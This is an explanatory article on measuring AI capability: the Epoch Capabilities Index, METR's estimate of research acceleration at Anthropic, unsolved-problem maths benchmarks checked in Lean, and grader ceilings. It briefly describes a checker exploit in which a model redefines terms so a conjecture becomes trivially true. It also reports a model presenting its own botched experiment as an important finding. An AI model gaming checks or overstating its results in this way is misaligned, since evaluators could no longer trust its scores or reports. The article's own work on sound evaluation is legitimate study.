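| A | 50% | not tested (5% expected) | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested (99% expected) | 88% | 5 |

Scores on X barely distinguish C from more capable models. A model with a capability of 6 would score 99.8% on X compared with C's 99.3%, but 95% on Y compared with C's 88%.

C's position depends on B, the only model with scores on both benchmarks. If a faulty set-up had lowered B's score on Y from 27% to 12%, the method would estimate Y's difficulty as 4 and C's capability as 6. The slope matters even more. If Y's slope were 0.5, the original scores would put Y at 4 and C at 8, so the step from B to C would be six units instead of three. Testing A on Y would help determine the slope, because A should score 5% if the slope is 1 and 12% if it is 0.5. The method therefore needs many models with scores on both older and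 newer benchmarks.

### The zero, the unit and the missing human

Like Elo ratings, the index measures relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval around any other score shows the uncertainty in that model's position relative to them.

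The index uses only the models' benchmark results, with no human scores, release dates or computing power in the calculation. It therefore has no human ceiling, but it also doesn't show which number would correspond to a person.

People still write most of the tasks and answer keys, and Epoch AI's staff choose the benchmarks. Epoch says it looks for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". The choice affects the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models would answer the same questions.

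### Current values

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. Later in November, Hong listed Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

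Small differences in score mean little. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169. Epoch's researchers then switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every model and so lets them compare two models directly. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

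A model's score can also change after its release. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. Each new result enters a joint calculation for all the models and benchmarks, so it can change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

### Are the intervals equal?

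Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a rise of a given size has the same effect on a benchmark's expected odds of success at any starting level. On WeirdML, for example, a ten-point rise multiplies the ratio of expected success to failure by about 2.2.

But this doesn't prove that the two rises are equal amounts of capability. Suppose the best index scores in four successive years are 130, 140, 150 and 170. Here is the same progress on three scales:

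| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Last gain compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 170 | 2 times as large |
| A number that doubles every 10 index points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 times as large |
| The index, with points above 150 counting half | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | the same |

All three scales predict exactly the same benchmark scores if the formula is rewritten to fit each scale. Therefore, no benchmark result can show whether progress doubled in speed, sped up sixfold or stayed steady.

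The choice of 130 and 150 as anchors doesn't affect this comparison. If Epoch used 0 and 1 instead, every gain would shrink by the same factor, and the last would still be twice the one before. The comparison would change only if Epoch stretched one part of the scale more than another.

The best argument for the index's own spacing is that it allows one simple curve for every benchmark, while the third scale needs a formula that changes abruptly at 150. This is a good reason to use the spacing to describe benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that equal steps took equal effort to achieve or have equal practical value.

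Time horizons offer a partial check. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons and found that a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 130 days, close to METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023.

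The two scales are closely related, but steady growth on the index corresponds to ever larger yearly gains in the horizon when it is measured in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the logarithm of the horizon is not quite an interval scale either.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

A company's safety commitments can depend on this kind of comparison. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets this threshold if capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

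METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, combined with Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

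Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds a lot of uncertainty that the interval does not include. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

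The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide to its progress.

#### A jump or a faster pace

A single unusually good model can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year, and one breakthrough adds an extra 8. Progress that year is 1.8 times the usual rate, but the next year's gain may be back to 10 points.

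Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Ho and colleagues tested how well an index of this kind can detect a change in the speed of progress. When they simulated models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further. METR did investigate, but only part of its findings is public.

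The spacing problem is also most serious at the top of the scale, where the newest models are and new benchmarks have few results. In the example with models A, B and C, halving the slope of the newer benchmark doubled the last step without changing the ranking. If the estimated slopes of Anthropic's newest benchmarks are too low, its recent progress will look too fast. People outside the company can't check this because most of the benchmarks are internal.

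#### Do independent measures agree?

One could argue that the acceleration can't be a quirk of one scale because other measures show it too. Two measures also sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best index score rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April, and METR's time horizons sped up in October.

Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress has increased by 90% on the index and 40% on time horizons. If five index points always matched one doubling of the horizon, the two percentages should be about the same. Both measures rely heavily on checkable tasks in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be smaller elsewhere, so this reliance could bias both measures in the same way.

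Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate that the company's more recent acceleration was by a factor of 1.97. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The measure is far too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, except that it determines which side of the threshold the company is on.

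METR had more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying this material could help other AI developers. METR's staff took the material into account when reaching their conclusion, which supports their judgement to some extent. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tries a different check. Progress comes from computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of that factor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because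 new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two numbers are close, but Cotra's comes from a simple economic model and the staff's from impressions of their own work.

Revenue is a measure that doesn't use benchmarks, and it has a true zero. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in the part of 2026 covered. However, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total grows, the combined rate rises even if neither company's growth speeds up.

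These checks make it unlikely that the whole acceleration comes from the spacing of one scale. They provide much weaker support for the claim that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast than for the claim that it is faster at all. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to more complicated work.

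### What one number hides

A model can lead the index and still be the wrong choice for a particular job. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering. On the mathematics version, Astra scored a record 170. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern among earlier models. Some Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ability profiles like those of Zhou and colleagues would show such differences directly.

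#### A trial on Epoch's own work

Epoch's researchers also tested whether models could do the researchers' own jobs. They chose 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that six models each received about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

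In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. That doesn't mean they did 65% of an employee's work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In one experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put far too much information in a graph, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

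None of the six models Hong tested in November met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index. This is consistent with their index scores, because the index only compares models with one another and has no mark for an adequate employee. An employer therefore can't tell from a record score whether to hand a job over to a model.

The trial has a reference ceiling. A score of 100% means the work is good enough to automate the task, so a model that did much better than an employee would get no extra credit. The researchers also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Removing such tasks keeps the trial difficult, but the average score can then understate progress.

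#### Averages and reliability

A high average can also hide unreliable performance. Suppose one system always answers the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly, while another has a 97% chance of getting any question right on each try. Both average 97%. If a question counts only when answered correctly five times in a row, the first system still scores 97%, but the second scores 86%. The Epoch index uses average scores, so the two systems would rate equally. In a job that requires many correct steps, this difference in reliability could matter more than a gap of several index points.

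### The need for harder benchmarks

The index has no maximum score, but its benchmarks do. Based on Epoch AI's slopes and difficulties, a model at 174 should score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, while a model at 184 should score about 99.97% and 96%. The difference on ARC-AGI is too small to measure, and the difference on WeirdML is not large.

Errors in a benchmark make this worse. If 2% of the answers in ARC-AGI's key were wrong, a model that solved everything would score 98%, which corresponds to an index value of about 164 on that curve. Any better model would also appear to have an index value of about 164 on that benchmark, unless someone corrected for the errors. Sound benchmarks are also hard to find. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

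New benchmarks also have to be introduced at the right time. If every model scores near zero, the results show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If every model scores near 100%, the benchmark has come too late. A new benchmark can be connected to an old one only if some models get middling scores on both, as B did in the example.

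That period can be short. On the video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to win at the basic difficulty to winning more than 90% of games in six months. The game's harder settings help. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. But the difficulty of that setting is also fixed, so two systems that win every game on it will tie.

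The index has a practical limit because Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would therefore have no index score until Epoch found harder ones.

The index also accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out those that use Elo-type ratings. Epoch's example, WebDev Arena, relies on human votes and has a grader ceiling. But the rule would also exclude ratings from games in which a computer determines the winner and both sides can keep improving. A win rate against a fixed opponent would fit the rule, but it would saturate once the best systems won every game.

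## Unsolved problems as tests, and how the answers are checked

The Epoch index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and people write most of the questions and answer keys. One alternative is to test systems on problems that nobody has solved. The human score on such a test is zero, so a system that solves even one problem has done something no person has.

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so they work as tests only if an answer is far easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Many unsolved problems in mathematics have the same property. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of such problems in January 2026, gives the example of a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians believe one exists, and a computer could quickly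 check a candidate, but no known technique finds one.

A human score of zero on an unsolved problem can mean that many experts failed or that hardly anyone tried. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI systems have solved some of them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. A few were famous and had a long history of partial results. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, considers solving these a turning point.

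### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Each step must follow from the axioms or from something already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. The kernel can reject an invalid step without being good at finding proofs, and it works the same way on easy theorems and deep ones.

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom built for Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

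A program called Comparator checks each submission separately from the computer the model worked on. The theorem must match the official statement exactly, including every definition behind it, and the proof may not rest on extra assumptions. Comparator then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. These checks block tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true, which resembles the exploit that Genewein and colleagues describe.

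A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that software had translated for the benchmark, and the other 50 came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model whose main result takes nine lines to state in Lean.

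Checking answers in Lean provides this certainty, but it also means the test partly measures skill at using Lean. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in code, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library doesn't contain yet. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. They also give no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians would often treat that as a final answer.

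### Counterexamples that anyone can compute

Some results can be checked without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v), which recovers the original numbers. The conjecture was that a rule has such an inverse whenever a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

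On 19 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said it was discovered using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A reader can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse.

Some disproofs don't provide an example to check. In 1931, Erdős began to study sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that no fraction is small enough. But its argument doesn't establish how many numbers a set needs before its largest can fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ, so nobody can check the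 result by calculating the sums in a published example.

Epoch AI's first benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, includes only problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem has its own program, called a verifier. If the task is to find a construction that works for every whole number, the verifier runs the model's method on several large cases that nobody has solved. Passing these tests is strong evidence that the method works in general, but not a proof.

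Custom verifiers can also be faulty. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution the test could accept. If the true share is 25%, a perfect system would score 75%, and nobody could tell from the score that it had reached the maximum. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can still solve the task when the conjecture is false, by proving the negation.

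### Records that a system can break

In other unsolved problems, the goal is to improve on the best known number. In the kissing problem, mathematicians look for the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593 in 2025. It uses language models to rewrite programs, runs and scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Anyone can check the record by calculating the distances between the 593 balls.

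Records have no reference ceiling. An arrangement of 600 balls would beat one of 594, even though both beat the best human arrangement. The same is true of training times in the NanoGPT speedrun that METR used.

However, the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how hard it was to achieve. One entrant might cut a training run from 200 seconds to 150 by fixing an obvious inefficiency, and the next might save five seconds with a new mathematical idea. The first saving is ten times larger, even though it was easier to find. METR (2026) counts AlphaEvolve's results and AI-assisted speedrun entries as contributions to AI research, but finds it difficult to judge their size relative to human effort. It adds that people mostly report successes.

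A system can also solve a problem with computing power instead of insight. Epoch AI warned that a company might solve one of Epoch's problems by running an optimised search on a supercomputer for a month, because few of the problems have been searched on that scale. Epoch also treats a record problem as solved once a system beats the original record. Beating the new record would be harder to interpret, because fewer people have tried to do it.

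### Success rates

Announcements of solved problems often leave out the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science and reported that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 4,000.

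Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 problems before testing five models. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets.

For its release of October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it received. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took computing power equivalent to about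 three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| Test | Problems | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | One attempt each, $300 limit |
| The same, with extra attempts | 68 | 5 | More than $220,000 in total |
| The same, solved by anyone by 29 October | 68 | 17 | Any method |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | Mostly one prompt each |

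At first, 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs, and the company promised to add more. Within days it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues did not regard the repairs as unusual for research mathematics, but they also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so to check most of the results, a reader needs either a Lean proof or an expert.

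The rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% of problems on which the model made progress with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company could raise its rate by selecting obscure problems, or lower it by including the hardest ones in mathematics, without changing the model.

The most famous result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the relevant ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Alpöge proved the full hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models at Anthropic, where he works.

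That proof is clear evidence that a person working with AI can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. But one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and because Alpöge is an expert, the proof doesn't show how far the models would have got without him.

### What does a solved problem count for?

A count of solutions gives every problem equal weight, whether experts have tried it for decades or never looked at it closely. It also counts related problems separately. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom think one new insight could solve all seven, though they would find that surprising. A system with that insight would score seven points, while a system with an equally deep insight about a different problem would score one.

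Epoch sorts the tasks in Open Problems into four tiers. A solution in the lowest tier would be moderately interesting to specialists, and one in the highest would be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an early success in the lowest tier, on a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove. The tiers form an ordinal scale, so the steps between them may be unequal. They also rank problems by importance, and an important problem can turn out to be easy.

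Epoch also asked the mathematicians who contributed its first 14 problems how much human effort a solution would take. They estimated that between two and 100 people had seriously tried each problem. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of success. The shortest answer was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. These guesses would place the problems on METR's time scale, but the contributors stressed that they might be no better than noise.

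Even a numerical bound doesn't provide a unit of difficulty. The October result lowered the bound on the real part from 1 to 7/8, and the November proof lowered it to 1/2. The second reduction is three times as large as the first, but it wasn't necessarily three times as hard. Alpöge could also read the October paper before finishing, so the two results don't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on equal terms.

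#### Solved problems drop out

Later models may learn a published solution in training, so the problem no longer measures discovery. Epoch AI removes solved problems from Open Problems and reports no percentage scores for individual models. Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The models Epoch had tested by then were all trained on data too old to contain the solutions. For later models, testers can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest.

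The remaining 51 are probably harder on average, because easier problems tend to be solved first. A new model that solves two of them would score 4%, compared with Astra's 3% on the original list, but the real difference is larger because Astra would score zero on these 51. Testers could keep the problems usable by hiding the solutions, but then mathematicians couldn't use them.

New open problems are easy to find, but their value is often unclear. The OEIS Open benchmark has 492 conjectures that software translated from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain.

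#### Counting depends on the budget

GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture, probably his oldest open problem, during the main benchmark run, but the solution doesn't count towards its score. OpenAI had not published the model's prices at the time, so the testers calculated its costs using an older model's rates. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405, which was $105 over the limit.

Repeated attempts at each problem give more information than a count of problems solved. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, at $47 to $271 each, but proved another in only one of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures. With such data from many systems, a logistic success curve could place problems and systems on one scale, but there is too little data for that now. Four of the five models scored zero in the main run, so the results rank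 Astra above them but can't rank those four.

Another possible unit is the cost per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom put at roughly $10,000 ($300 divided by a 3% success rate). Costs form a ratio scale, but the cost per solution could fall because computing gets cheaper or because a system solves many easy problems, so a lower cost would not show whether the system can solve anything harder.

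### The grader ceiling

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. No program can decide whether a historical explanation is right or whether a research plan is the best one available. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. It gives two valid proofs the same mark, even if one introduces a method that other mathematicians use for decades. Lean also doesn't measure the ability to find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas, or intermediate statements, is often much harder than proving them.

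The First Proof project used human referees, who could consider novelty and clarity as well as validity and ask for revisions. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not published proofs for. In the second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission passed. The referees' verdicts were subjective, and the organisers would have to repeat the whole process for every new system.

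A referee who misses some errors doesn't necessarily create a grader ceiling. Suppose two systems write 100 proofs each, and 20 of the first system's proofs and four of the second's contain serious errors. A referee who catches half of the flawed proofs from each system would pass 90 of the first system's proofs and 98 of the second's. The gap shrinks from 16 proofs to 8, but the systems' order stays the same, and marking more proofs would make that order clearer.

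More marking doesn't help if the only errors left are ones the referee never notices. This limits both voters in chatbot arenas and METR's staff when they judge test designs. Tests generated from algorithmic complexity avoid the problem because a program can compute the score.

### Models that look for each other's errors

Marro and colleagues try to raise the grader ceiling by giving people a smaller job. A person may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is correct but still be able to see that one particular step is wrong once someone points it out. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro and colleagues build a whole test on this difference:

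1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for faults in both. One confirmed fault removes the question.
3. The other models answer the question.
4. The question's author accepts each answer or names a specific fault in it.
5. The two models debate the alleged fault for up to five turns each, and the uninvolved models vote on it. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise people decide, looking only at the disputed claim.

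A critic can claim that an answer contains an error, that the question is badly defined, or that the answer is too obscure to check. The critic must support each claim with a witness, which is evidence that a person can verify from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample to one step. An answer counts as correct if nobody establishes a fault in it.

The scores come from a logistic success curve:

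P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder or easier this question is than the author model's other questions. The software estimates all three from the results, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty.

#### The experiment

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the resulting 352 questions received 2,464 answers. The judges, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, needed about 90 hours in total.

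The answering scores ranked the models much as three mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Scores computed from some of the questions also correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome.

People will not always be stronger than the systems they judge, so the experimenters also tried replacing the human judges with weak models. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking hardly changed. Recognising an error was evidently much easier for the models than avoiding one. In a separate check that used GPT-5.4 as the reference, their judgements of alleged errors agreed with it 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%.

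This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for systems far beyond people. The human judges could still understand the disputes, and nobody had trained the models to write errors that are hard to explain. People also see only the claims on which the models disagree, so they never see a mistake that all the judging models share. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The figure was at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models, which could mean that they make few errors or that they make the same ones.

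The method also needs models of similar strength. If one model can answer every question its rivals write, the test has an item ceiling, and if its rivals can't find the faults in its answers, those faults don't count against it.

#### The main assumption

Marro and colleagues assume that someone can briefly demonstrate the fault in a wrong answer. This is reasonable for mathematics and much of programming, where a failing test can expose a bug. It is doubtful for a business strategy whose only fault is that a much better one existed, or for a historical argument that gives slightly too much weight to one cause. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fully holds in only some fields.

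An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because a stronger critic may later find an error that earlier critics missed. The testers can then rerun the criticism on the same questions and recalculate the scores, which makes the test easier to update than one with a fixed answer key.

### What an evaluator can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains in general terms why a grader ceiling exists. An evaluator must give the same verdict on any two things it can't tell apart, so it can certify only the distinctions it can draw.

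A pass sets a lower limit on what a system can distinguish, but no upper limit. Harder questions don't change this if the evaluator still can't tell the best answers apart. A second evaluator helps only if it can distinguish answers that the first can't. If one referee notices only algebra errors and another notices only missing assumptions, together they can sort proofs into four groups, those with neither fault, only an algebra error, only a missing assumption, or both. A third referee who also notices only algebra errors would not add any groups.

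In Mahran's model, an evaluator either can or can't make a given distinction. Real referees may notice a gap on one reading and miss it on the next, so repeated marking can recover more distinctions than the model implies. The basic limit still applies to flaws that no referee ever notices.

The argument doesn't refute critique-based testing, because critics point out differences that the human judge would miss. A person who would never have found the gap on page 37 may recognise it when a critic explains it. The evaluator is then the person together with the critics, and its ceiling is higher than the person's alone. Two answers still tie if no critic can find the difference between them, or if the person can't follow the explanation.

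An evaluator doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system it tests. The Lean kernel could not have found the 199-page proof about the zeta function, but it can distinguish that proof from a copy with one invalid step. The kernel can't determine whether the proof contains an important new idea, so mathematicians have to read the paper to find out.
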